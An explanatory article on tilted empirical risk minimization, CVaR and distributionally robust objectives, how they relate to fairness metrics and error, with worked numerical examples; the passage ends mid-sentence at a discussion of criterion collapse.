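# Tilted and worst-case training objectives when fairness or interpretability conflicts with error

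## Training objectives, error and fairness metrics

Tilted empirical risk minimization trains a machine-learning model by giving extra weight to the examples on which the model does worst. It is one of a family of risk-averse or worst-case training objectives, several of which closely resemble objectives used in finance, where a rare ruinous loss can matter more than the average return. Researchers often recommend these objectives to improve fairness. A model can do well on average and still fail badly on a small group of people, so it seems sensible to focus training on those failures. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025), for instance, presents a positive tilt as promoting fairness because it magnifies large individual losses.

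The training objective usually differs from the standard by which a model is judged. For example, a developer might train a lending model on an objective that stresses bad outcomes, and an auditor might later measure the gap in approval rates between two groups of applicants, or ask whether a loan officer can follow how the model reached a decision. The objective may not have helped with either. Holland (2024) remarked in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* that tilted empirical risk minimization may not be trustworthy with very flexible models when the metric of interest, such as fairness or interpretability, is at odds with the error rate.

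Whether that doubt is right depends on three separate choices, which are easy to run together: the loss, the criterion and the metric.

### Loss, criterion and metric

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is on one example. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 if the model's decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its average over the population is the error, which is the probability that a decision is wrong.

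Although the zero-one loss, which counts wrong decisions, is the usual measure for evaluating classifiers, almost nobody trains with it. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives two reasons: minimising it directly is a combinatorial problem, and its derivative is zero wherever it exists. The zero derivative is a problem for neural networks because they learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Such a small adjustment hardly ever changes a decision, so the zero-one loss stays the same and the gradient doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights.

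Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in. The usual one for two classes is the logistic loss. The model gives each input a score s, the true label y is +1 or −1, the decision is the sign of s, and the loss is

log(1 + exp(−y × s)).

The logistic loss at a score of zero is log 2, about 0.69. The loss shrinks towards zero as the score moves further to the correct side, and grows roughly in proportion to the size of the score as it moves further to the wrong side. The score also corresponds to a probability. A logistic loss of 0.1 means that the model gave the true label a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 2.0 means a probability of about 14%.

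A surrogate is consistent if any sequence of models that drives the average surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the error to its minimum. Frank restates a known theorem that a convex surrogate is consistent exactly when it has a negative derivative at zero. The logistic loss meets this condition. But the theorem allows the score to be any function of the input, and it applies only to the average of the surrogate loss. Holland points out that the classical theory relies heavily on averaging, so summarising the losses differently can change the relation between surrogate and error.

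A model produces a loss for each case, and the criterion summarises the distribution of these losses as a single number to minimise. The default criterion is the mean. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, treat the criterion as a design decision separate from the loss and the model, and argue that the field has little reason to use the mean besides technical convenience and historical precedent. They list cases in which the mean is a poor guide, such as models that are optimal on average but much worse for under-represented groups. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give the example of a medical treatment policy, which should be effective on average without exposing any individual patient to a worst-case outcome.

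Finally, the metric is whatever someone uses to judge the finished model. It may be error, or it may be a quantity that no summary of the losses measures, such as a difference in approval rates. An ordinary project might combine a logistic loss, a tilted criterion and a metric that compares two demographic groups, and improving the objective would not guarantee an improvement in the metric.

### From the average to the worst case

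Write L₁ to Lₙ for the losses on n training examples. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard method, minimises their average:

(1/n) × (L₁ + … + Lₙ).

Tilted ERM, or TERM, which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023) set out in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, minimises this instead:

(1/t) × log[ (1/n) × (exp(t × L₁) + … + exp(t × Lₙ)) ].

The exponential inflates large losses far more than small ones before the averaging. The logarithm and the division by t, the tilt parameter, then bring the result back to the scale of the original losses. As t approaches 0, the formula gives the plain average, and as t grows without limit, it gives the largest single loss. A negative tilt gives large losses less weight, which is useful when they come from corrupted data, but the fairness argument is only about positive tilts. In finance, the same formula is called entropic risk, and some papers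 write gamma for t.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is blunter. It is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases, which this account writes as τ. On a finite sample one sorts the losses and averages the largest τ × n of them, rounding that number up. For a whole population, the equivalent formula is

the minimum over v of: v + (1/τ) × E[max(L − v, 0)],

where E stands for the average over the population. The best threshold v turns out to be the loss that marks off the worst fraction τ, so losses below it drop out of the calculation altogether. (Holland's notation uses β for the share left out, so β is 1 − τ.)

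Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) starts from a different worry, that the cases a model meets in use may not be distributed like the training data. The developer picks a set of alternative distributions and minimises the worst average loss over the set:

the maximum over Q in the set of: E_Q[L],

where E_Q is the average when cases follow the distribution Q. The alternatives are often reweighted versions of the data, in which some examples count for more and others for less.

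Seen this way the methods are close relatives. Löhr and colleagues note that CVaR is itself a worst case over reweightings, with a cap: no case may count for more than 1/τ times its original share. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) describes tilted ERM as a worst case over reweightings too, with a penalty in place of the cap. Written out, the tilted value is the largest attainable value of

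E_Q[L] − (1/t) × KL(Q, data),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the reweighted distribution departs from the original one. A larger tilt makes the penalty cheaper, so the worst case can concentrate on fewer examples.

How wide should the set of alternatives be? Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that a very general set can produce overly pessimistic models, which prepare for distributions nobody will ever meet. Their alternative is group DRO. The developer divides the training data into groups in advance and allows only whole groups to gain or lose weight. The worst mixture of groups can always be one that puts all its weight on a single group, so the formula reduces to

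the maximum over groups g of: the average loss in group g.

Waterbirds, one of their datasets, consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds placed on backgrounds of water or land. The four combinations of bird and background are the groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

For example, suppose we compare two models on ten training examples. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on nine of them and 2.0 on the tenth. Model B has a loss of 0.4 on all ten.

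| Criterion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (ERM) | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Tilted, t = 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Tilted, t = 5 | 1.54 | 0.40 |
| Average of the worst 20% (CVaR) | 1.05 | 0.40 |
| Maximum | 2.00 | 0.40 |

Model A has the better mean, but model B is better on every other row. The worst 20% of ten examples is two examples, so model A's CVaR is the average of 2.0 and 0.1, or 1.05. For its tilted value at t = 1, the ten exponentials average about 1.73, and the logarithm of that average is 0.55.

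The bad example's share of the total weight in each training step may be more informative than these numbers. Under ERM its share is a tenth. Tilted ERM weights each example in proportion to exp(t × loss), which gives the bad example about 43% of the weight at t = 1 and more than 99.9% at t = 5, where the other nine examples have almost no effect on the direction of the model's update. CVaR at 20% caps the share at one half.

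For group DRO, the answer depends on the choice of groups. Model A's worst group average loss is 0.48 if the bad example is in a group of five and 1.05 if it is in a group of two.

If the losses are logistic, model A gets one decision in ten wrong, because a loss of 2.0 is above 0.69, the loss for an undecided score. Model B gets none wrong. Model A therefore has the higher error despite its lower average surrogate loss. This does not contradict the consistency theorem, because the theorem allows the model to be any function, while the developer here can choose only between A and B.

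### The best classifier and the flexible model

The inputs limit how low a classifier's error can go. Suppose that 70% of loan applicants with a particular record repay. A deterministic rule that uses only the record must make the same prediction for all of them. If it predicts repayment, it will be wrong about 30% of them, and if it predicts default, it will be wrong about 70%. The Bayes-optimal classifier gives the prediction that is less likely to be wrong for each input. With two classes, it predicts the positive outcome exactly when the probability of that outcome, given the input, is above one half. Its probability of error at each input is the smaller of the two class probabilities, so its overall error is zero only when the inputs fully determine the outcome.

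Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *Classification* notes that the threshold of one half comes from weighting both kinds of mistake equally, and that unequal weights would move it. It also cautions that the optimal rule is a theoretical construction that may be impossible to build from the available data, since a finite sample will miss many possible inputs.

How closely a model can fit its training sample depends on its capacity, which is roughly how flexible its class of models is in fitting any sample. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who judges mangoes by colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and a classifier marks off the part where the good ones lie. Linear separators can only draw one straight line. Quadratic separators have a higher capacity, and the class of all polynomial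 separators has infinite capacity. The capacity of a neural network grows with its size, in particular the number of weights.

With a straight line, moving the line to classify one mango correctly may misclassify another, so it matters a good deal whether the criterion stresses the average mango or the worst one. These trade-offs vanish in the theoretical limit of an unrestricted model, whose score can be any function of the input (strictly, any "measurable" function, which excludes only pathological cases). The score at one input can then change without affecting the score at any other. Holland's theorem about tilted objectives concerns this limit.

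Large neural networks at first seem to be in the same position, because they can interpolate, meaning that they can fit their training data perfectly, with every training loss close to zero. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known demonstration. The researchers replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, with random ones and trained several standard networks. The networks still reached zero or nearly zero training error, but they classified only about 10% of new images correctly, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without any retuning. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples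 with d input values each.

But that proof is about a finite sample, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish it from the older results on which functions a network can represent over the entire range of inputs. Conflating the two causes a good deal of confusion. In the earlier example, 70% of the applicants repay. If the training data include just one of them, and that one defaulted, an interpolating network will learn "default" for that record, while the Bayes-optimal classifier predicts repayment. A perfect fit also doesn't determine the predictions for inputs between the training examples, because many functions agree on the training set and disagree elsewhere. Which one the developer ends up with depends on the architecture and the training algorithm. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the algorithm may reach only part of what the architecture could express, so the effective capacity can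 be smaller than the nominal one.

The choice of criterion can stop mattering both when a network interpolates its training data and when the model is unrestricted, but for different reasons. An interpolating network has near-zero loss on every training example, so the mean, tilted value and maximum of those losses are near zero too. Sagawa and colleagues make this point for group DRO, noting that a model with zero training loss is optimal for both the average and the worst group. In the unrestricted model, the losses do not vanish, because even the best rule gets some of the loan applicants wrong. If two criteria lead to the same decisions there, those decisions are best across the whole population under both criteria, which is a much stronger result than agreement on a training set.

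### Measuring fairness and interpretability

Worst-group error, the error on the group where the model does worst, is the fairness metric closest to the worst-case objectives. It can be much higher than the overall error. When Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary ERM model on Waterbirds, its error on new images was 2.7% on average and 40% in the worst group.

Parity metrics measure something else, namely a gap between groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define the two that come up most often alongside demographic parity, which is the oldest and plainest idea:

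- Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group. For a lender, P(approve | group 1) = P(approve | group 2).
- Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate, meaning that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to.
- Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates, so people who would default must have the same chance of a loan as well.

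A hypothetical lender uses a model to screen 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group 1, 60 would repay, and the model approves 54 of them along with 8 of the 40 who would default. In group 2, 30 would repay, and the model approves 24 of them along with 7 of the 70 who would default.

| Quantity | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 62% | 31% | 31 points |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
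| Approval rate among those who would default | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Error | 14% | 13% | 1 point |

Judged by error, the two groups fare almost identically. The model nevertheless misses demographic parity by 31 points and equal opportunity by 10.

Lowering worst-group error always means that the worst-off group gets better decisions. Parity metrics measure gaps between groups, and a gap can close because one group does better or because the other does worse. Suppose the lender refuses six more applicants in group 1 who would have repaid. The approval rate among those who would repay is now 80% in both groups, so equal opportunity holds exactly. But worst-group error has risen from 14% to 20%, and nobody in group 2 is better off. An objective that pushes losses down is at least aimed at lowering worst-group error, but it may not narrow a gap and could widen one.

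Calibration applies to a model's scores, before anyone turns them into decisions. Scores are calibrated if 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7 have the positive outcome, and likewise for every other value. *Classification* warns against reading a score as the probability for one particular person, since calibration describes everyone who shares the score. Calibration can hold for the population but fail within a group, so a stricter version, calibration by group, requires the same match inside each group.

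A risk-averse criterion can worsen a model's calibration without changing its error. Löhr and colleagues give an example in which the true probabilities of two outcomes are 80% and 20%. A model that minimises the average log loss (the logistic loss, written in terms of probabilities) predicts these probabilities. With the CVaR objective and its threshold v held at 0.5, the optimal prediction is about 61% and 39%. The more likely outcome still has the higher predicted probability, so the decision and the error stay the same.

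Interpretability has no standard formula of this kind. A metric might measure a countable property of the model, such as the number of features or rules behind a decision, or how people perform on a test, such as how often they correctly predict what the model will do.

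## The case for tilted and worst-case objectives

Suppose a speech recogniser gets 4% of requests wrong for most of its users and 30% wrong for a minority with a different accent. If the minority makes up 5% of users, the overall error is 5.3%, and a developer who looks only at that number will conclude that the system works well. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use the term representation disparity for a low average loss combined with a high loss in some small group. They attribute it to the training objective, average loss, which weights each group by its size. When a model can't serve everyone well, a slight improvement for a large group can therefore outweigh much worse performance for a small one.

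### The moral argument

Hashimoto and colleagues treat accuracy as a resource that a developer distributes among users, following a rule from the philosopher John Rawls. His difference principle, a form of maximin reasoning, favours the arrangement that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. For a machine-learning model, that means minimising the worst group's average loss, as group DRO does. Rawls also argued that this arrangement would be stable, because minorities would consent to it and try to maintain it.

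*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) starts from another of Rawls's ideas. The developer imagines being one of the people subject to the model, without knowing which one. A risk-averse person in that position would give up some average benefit to avoid the chance of a very bad outcome. Heidari and colleagues therefore score a model by the average of b^α, where b is the benefit a person gets from it and α lies between 0 and 1. A lower α means more aversion to risk. They compare four models that each serve five people. The scores at α = 0.5 are as follows.

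| Model | Benefits to the five people | Total benefit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 for everyone | 4.0 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.884 |
| 3 | 1.0 for everyone | 5.0 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 5.0 | 0.996 |

When two models have the same total, a risk-averse score ranks the more equal one higher. It also ranks model 4 above model 1, even though model 1 is more equal. Four of the five people gain at least 0.1 under model 4, and the fifth loses only 0.02. A measure of equality alone can improve when some people lose and nobody gains, which political philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality. The objection also applies to the parity metrics, as the earlier lender example showed, but a risk-averse score can't improve in such a case.

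Tilted ERM has the same structure, with an exponential in place of the power. If a loss of L harms a person by exp(t × L), ranking models by average harm gives the same order as ranking them by tilted value, because taking the logarithm and dividing by a positive t preserves the order. However, Heidari and colleagues' ranking is unchanged when everyone's benefit doubles, whereas the tilted ranking is unchanged when everyone's loss rises by the same amount.

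Heidari and colleagues also used their measure in training, as a floor on average utility. As they raised the floor, the differences between social groups in false positive and false negative rates consistently shrank. This is some evidence that a risk-averse objective can help with a parity metric. However, accuracy also fell, and the effect on demographic parity was less regular and depended on the kind of task.

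Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is open to the same objections as Rawls's maximin principle, including the charge of extreme risk aversion. They mention the economist John Harsanyi's alternative, which adds up everyone's welfare but with diminishing returns. Someone who rejects maximin could still favour a moderate tilt, which is arguably closer to Harsanyi's view than to Rawls's because every person's loss still counts.

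### Comparing groups by their losses

To apply any of this to groups, a developer needs a measure of how badly each group fares. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, use the group's average loss. They define a perfectly fair model as one with the same average loss in every group, which for the zero-one loss means the same error. Since a developer can't guarantee perfect equality from a finite sample, they minimise

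average loss + λ × (spread of the groups' average losses),

where λ sets how heavily inequality counts, and the spread might be the standard deviation. They connect objectives of this kind to the theory of risk measures in finance. One special case minimises the CVaR of the group losses, meaning the average over the worst-off groups.

Williamson and Menon's CVaR objective has practical advantages over some earlier fairness methods. It is convex if the underlying loss is, whereas some earlier methods produced non-convex objectives, on which gradient descent can get stuck in a poor solution. It also allows for many groups or even a continuous characteristic, while other methods could handle only two groups.

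If λ is too large, the objective can reward making a group worse off. With two groups of equal size, the standard deviation is half the gap between their average losses. If those losses are 0.2 and 0.6, the overall average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so at λ = 1 the objective equals 0.6, the loss of the worse-off group. The same is true for any two groups of equal size, so for them the method at λ = 1 is group DRO. At λ = 2 the objective equals 0.8, and raising the better-off group's loss from 0.2 to 0.4 would reduce it to 0.7 without helping anyone. The CVaR version avoids this problem because raising a loss never lowers an average of the largest losses.

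Equal losses are also only one definition of fairness, and the hypothetical lender nearly met it despite its large gap in approval rates. The approach suits people who think fairness means equally good predictions for everyone better than it suits those who think fairness concerns who gets the loans.

*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) combines the risks of several groups with a penalty on their deviation from the average risk. The survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) points out that a developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. Applying a risk measure to individual losses limits the upper tail of the losses across everyone, including any group the developer can't identify.

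### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues add an argument that doesn't depend on accepting Rawls's ethics. People whom a system serves badly tend to stop using it. They then supply no more data, so the next version of the model serves their group even worse, and more of them leave. The researchers call this disparity amplification, and model it round by round:

users next round = users now × fraction who stay + new users.

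They apply this to each group separately, and assume that the fraction who stay falls as the group's average loss rises.

One of their examples has two groups, at −1 and +1 on a line. The model picks a single number, and each user's loss is the squared distance from it. With equal groups, ERM picks 0, so everyone has a loss of 1. If the fraction who stay is exp(−loss), 37% of each group stays. If the first group happens to make up 55% of users, ERM picks the mean, −0.1, which gives the larger group a loss of 0.81 and the smaller one a loss of 1.21. About 44% of the larger group then stays, but only 30% of the smaller one. The imbalance grows in the next round even if equal numbers of new users join both groups. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the fair starting point is unstable here, so a model that starts out treating two groups equally can become unfair with no change in the training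 method.

Their remedy is a form of DRO that needs no group labels. The developer only supplies a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. Dropping everyone outside a group is itself one way to reweight the data, so if the set of allowed reweightings is wide enough to include it, the worst average over the set can't be lower than that group's average loss. Minimising the former therefore puts a ceiling on the latter, whichever group it is. The researchers measure the size of a reweighting by its chi-squared divergence, the average squared change in the examples' relative weights, and the resulting objective resembles CVaR:

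the minimum over v of: v + C × √E[max(L − v, 0)²],

where C is a constant that grows as the smallest group shrinks. The main difference is the square, which gives the largest losses extra emphasis.

The upper bound on worst-group loss is close to the true value when losses differ mainly between groups, but it can be far too high when they differ mainly within groups. With the zero-one loss, for example, the worst-case reweighting may put all its weight on misclassified examples from every group.

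In a simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues repeatedly trained a logistic regression on two groups of users, represented as points in a plane. The best straight boundary for either group did no better than chance on the other, but a compromise boundary classified both well. Under ERM, accuracy on the minority group fell quickly after about 300 rounds in most runs. With DRO, it stayed at about 80%, and was still 75% when the minority made up only 1% of users.

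They also tested autocomplete systems on people. The training data were 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained five ERM models and five DRO models, with the share of African-American English ranging from 10% to 90%. Then 1,000 Amazon Mechanical Turk participants each retyped ten tweets with the help of one system and gave feedback. For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of people who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell only slightly for the majority dialect.

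This is good evidence that the objective can improve an outcome users care about, but the setting was favourable. The bigram models predicted each word from the previous word alone, so they had to compromise wherever the next word differs between dialects. The researchers assigned participants to a dialect by giving them tweets in it, and simulated the long-run changes in user numbers from the survey answers. The participants' comments also suggest that they valued help with slang more than with common words, so some of the gain may come from a mismatch between the training loss and what people wanted.

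Hashimoto and colleagues themselves consider the method unsuitable for classifiers that decide on loans, criminality or admissions. The high-loss "minority" it protects may not be the demographic group that has suffered discrimination.

### How the tilt works in training

Tilted ERM averages the examples' gradients, weighting each in proportion to exp(t × loss). For two examples with losses of 0.5 and 1.5, the weights are as follows.

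| Tilt | Weight of the example with loss 0.5 | Weight of the example with loss 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% |

The weights depend only on the difference between the two losses, multiplied by t, so they change during training. If the worse example's loss falls from 1.5 to 0.7 while the other's stays at 0.5, its weight at t = 3 falls from 95% to 65%. If a developer instead counted each example of a rare class ten times, the extra weight would stay fixed whether or not the class still had a high loss.

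To see how raising t affects people, suppose a model must again pick one number, this time for ten people. Nine want 0 and one wants 1, and each person's loss is the squared distance between the model's number and the one they want.

| Tilt | Number picked | Loss for each of the nine | Loss for the tenth person | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
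| 5 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) prove in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* that this pattern holds for a certain class of models. As a positive tilt rises, the largest loss of the best solution never increases and the average loss never decreases. They also state that the variance of the losses never increases. By setting the tilt, the developer can therefore choose how much average performance to give up to improve the worst case.

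The 2023 paper by Li and colleagues has a narrower result on variance. It concerns small increases in t, and measures the variance with the examples weighted by the current tilt. Since the weights are equal at t = 0, the result does imply that moving from ERM to a slight positive tilt reduces the ordinary variance. The reason is visible in an approximation for small t:

tilted value ≈ average loss + (t/2) × variance of the losses.

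For the earlier model with nine losses of 0.1 and one of 2.0, this approximation gives 0.306 at t = 0.1, and the exact value is 0.307. A slight tilt is therefore nearly the same as penalizing the model for uneven performance.

The other main advantage of the tilted loss is that it is smooth at every finite t. The maximum loss has a kink wherever the worst example changes, and its gradient depends on that example alone. However, the tilted loss's curvature can grow in proportion to t, which forces gradient descent to take smaller steps. Li and colleagues' worst-case bounds on training time grow exponentially with t, but their solvers took no more than two to three times as long as ERM in every application they tried.

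The formula for the weights carries over to neural networks, as do the limits at the average and the maximum, since they require only a differentiable loss. But Li and colleagues prove their results on variance, and on the trade-off between average and maximum loss, for generalized linear models, which include linear regression with squared loss and logistic regression. The theory also assumes that no single setting of the model makes the gradient of every example zero. This excludes a model that fits each example as well as possible, as a large network nearly does when it interpolates. Li and colleagues say that their theory doesn't cover neural networks, and they rely on experiments there.

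### Experiments with tilted ERM

The experiment closest to demographic fairness used principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data by projecting them onto a few dimensions. Li and colleagues applied it to credit records with 21 features each, covering 24,629 people in a group with more education and 5,371 in a group with less. Each group's loss was the extra error from using a shared projection instead of the best one for that group, and the tilt applied to these two losses. At t = 200, the losses became almost identical, matching an existing minimax method whose solver needs much more computation. At t = 10, the gap narrowed less and the larger group's loss rose less. The model is small and linear, the researchers measured its loss on the training data, and it makes no decisions about people.

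In a second experiment, 23 sensors together trained a linear classifier to recognise vehicles. Standard training gave an average accuracy of 85.3% across sensors, but only 42.1% on the worst tenth. A tilt of 0.1 between sensors raised accuracy on the worst tenth to 70.7% without changing the average. An earlier method designed for this setting did about as well, with 70.4%.

The most detailed results for imbalanced classes come from a logistic regression with 160 features that predicts whether an HIV enzyme will cut a given protein fragment. The dataset has 6,590 examples, with about four in the common class for each one in the rare class. Li and colleagues tilted between the classes and measured accuracy on new examples.

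| Method | Rare class | Common class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.2% | 96.6% | 93.4% |
| CVaR | 84.4% | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Tilted, t = 0.1 | 84.0% | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Tilted, t = 50 | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.4% |
| ERM with a threshold of 0.26 | 91.6% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

At t = 50, the two classes have nearly equal accuracy, and the rare class gains almost ten points over ERM. In the same experiment, Li and colleagues achieved most of that gain without changing the training objective, by moving the ordinary ERM model's decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.26 (last row). The tilted model's overall accuracy was 0.7 points higher than that of the ERM model with the moved threshold.

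Label noise is a danger for any method that emphasises high losses, because mislabelled examples have high losses too. Li and colleagues respond with a two-level version that uses a negative tilt within each class, to reduce the influence of likely labelling errors, and a positive tilt between classes. They tested it on the same data after reducing the rare class to a ratio of one to twenty, and then again after shuffling 30% of the labels.

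| Method | Rare class, clean labels | Overall, clean labels | Rare class, noisy labels | Overall, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.3% | 88.8% | 24.0% | 83.1% |
| CVaR | 62.1% | 90.6% | 25.2% | 83.4% |
| A DRO method (RobustRegRisk) | 62.2% | 90.6% | 5.1% | 79.2% |
| Focal loss | 80.6% | 91.8% | 56.5% | 89.0% |
| HAR | 81.7% | 92.6% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Tilted, with class and example levels | 83.6% | 92.1% | 77.8% | 90.0% |

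Focal loss puts more weight on hard examples, and HAR is a regularisation method designed for data with both rare classes and noisy labels. With clean labels, the tilted model did best on the rare class. With noisy labels, it was slightly behind HAR on the rare class and ahead overall. The DRO method's accuracy on the rare class fell from 62.2% with clean labels to 5.1% with noisy ones, so an objective that stresses high losses without allowing for noise can do worse than ERM on the class it should help. Li and colleagues similarly warn that a badly chosen tilt in their own method could amplify biased or corrupted examples when the developer doesn't understand the data well.

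There is less evidence on deep networks. In one test, Li and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s with very few examples of one digit. At t = 100, its accuracy was similar to or higher than that of the best competing methods. One of these, LearnReweight, needs an extra balanced dataset and three gradient calculations per update.

The harder test used a 32-layer network on the CIFAR-10 images. The researchers kept only a tenth of the training images in four classes and swapped 40% of the labels between similar ones, such as cats and dogs. Accuracy on the rare classes was 52.9% for ERM, 58.5% for two-level tilting and 63.5% for HAR. On the common classes, it was 94.4%, 91.3% and 94.3%. Tilting did help the rare classes in a deep network, but it lowered accuracy on the common ones by three points. HAR was more accurate than tilting on both, but it required training the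 network twice.

None of these experiments measured a gap in approval rates or true positive rates between demographic groups. In the classification tests, "fairness" meant accuracy on a rare class or on a badly served device. Where there was a trade-off, Li and colleagues tried several values of t on validation data and kept the fairest one that didn't harm average performance. Some of the improvement in fairness may therefore come from checking the metric directly rather than from the tilted objective.

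### New cases and streaming data

Fairness matters for people outside the training sample, but training uses only the losses in that sample. With a positive tilt, the sample's tilted value can be far from the population's, because rare cases with high losses carry so much weight. Suppose that 0.1% of a population has a loss of 5 and everyone else has a loss of 0.1. At t = 2, the tilted value for the population is 1.57. But a random sample of 500 people has a 61% chance of including nobody from the small group, in which case its tilted value is only 0.1.

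A generalization bound limits how far an objective's value in the population is likely to exceed its value in the sample. Li and colleagues left such bounds for tilted ERM to future work. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) gives them for a related family of objectives that includes CVaR over subgroups. Each objective is the worst weighted average of the subgroups' losses, with a cap on how far any subgroup's weight can rise above its normal level. A bound on this average is directly relevant to the worst-served subgroups, but it only limits how far their loss is likely to exceed the loss in the training data. It doesn't guarantee that their loss is low or limit the gap in approval rates.

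Another problem arises when data arrive one example at a time. The average then has a single term, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the tilted loss is just the ordinary loss, whatever the value of t. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* restores the tilt by dropping the logarithm, so that each step minimises

(1/t) × exp(t × L).

Without the logarithm, each example's gradient has a weight of exp(t × L). Averaged over a dataset, this objective has the same best solution as ordinary tilted ERM, because the logarithm doesn't change which model is best. But the weights no longer add up to one, so a single large loss can produce an enormous step. The researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth of its ERM value for two of the three optimisers they used with a positive tilt in classification.

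The paper tests the method by training a linear classifier on synthetic data in which 10% of the points belong to a rare class. At t = 0.2, the classifier found more of the rare points but also raised more false alarms. The paper describes this as a gain in fairness. If the rare points were people, whether they would agree would depend on what happens to those flagged. A higher detection rate is welcome in a screening test for a treatable disease, but much less so in a search for suspected fraud.

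## The case that tilting an unrestricted model only minimises error

Most of the evidence that tilting helps comes from models that have to compromise, such as a linear classifier or a single number chosen for ten people. But three papers conclude that, for classifiers that can treat each input separately, the decisions that minimise ordinary error also minimise many of the worst-case objectives. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved the first such results, for DRO, in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) added CVaR in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, and Holland extended the argument to a wider family that includes tilted ERM. Holland calls this criterion collapse, meaning that a model which is optimal under one criterion is automatically optimal under another.

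The argument is simplest for the zero-one loss, where it needs almost no assumptions. For smooth training losses, it needs more, including that the model is unrestricted.

### When every loss is zero or one

Under the zero-one loss, a fraction e of cases have a loss of 1 and all the others have a loss of 0, where e is the error. So e determines the whole distribution of losses, and any criterion that looks only at this distribution is a function of e. For tilted ERM, the average of exp(t × loss) is e × exp(t) + (1 − e), so the tilted value is

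(1/t) × log(1 + e × (exp(t) − 1)).

For CVaR over the worst fraction τ, there are two cases. If e is smaller than τ, the worst fraction contains all the mistakes and some correct decisions, and its average loss is e/τ. If e is larger, the worst fraction contains nothing but mistakes, and its average loss is 1. CVaR is therefore

min(1, e/τ).

| Error | Tilted, t = 1 | Tilted, t = 5 | CVaR, worst 20% |
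|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The numbers in each column never fall as the error rises, so the model with the lowest error is optimal under all of these criteria. This is true for any set of models, however restricted, because error is the only property of a model that the formulas use.

In the last two rows, the tilted value differs between errors of 20% and 30%, but CVaR over the worst 20% is the same for both. Zhai and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that a model with minimal error always minimises CVaR, and that the two objectives have the same minimisers if the lowest achievable error is below τ. If even the best model errs on more than a fraction τ of cases, every model has a CVaR of 1, so they all minimise CVaR, including the one with the highest error.

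Hu and colleagues had already proved the corresponding result for DRO in their Theorem 1. They consider every reweighting of the data whose f-divergence from the original (such as the Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared divergence) is within a fixed limit. With the zero-one loss, a worst-case reweighting can give all the mistakes one higher weight and all the correct decisions one lower weight. The worst-case loss therefore depends only on how many cases the model gets wrong, not on which ones. As long as the worst-case loss is below 1, one model has a lower worst-case loss than another exactly when it has a lower error.

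This affects how developers tune models as well as how they train them. Suppose a developer tries several regularisation strengths and keeps the one with the lowest worst-case zero-one loss on held-out data. Hu and colleagues point out that this will select the strength with the lowest ordinary error.

Holland's Proposition 5 covers all criteria of the form

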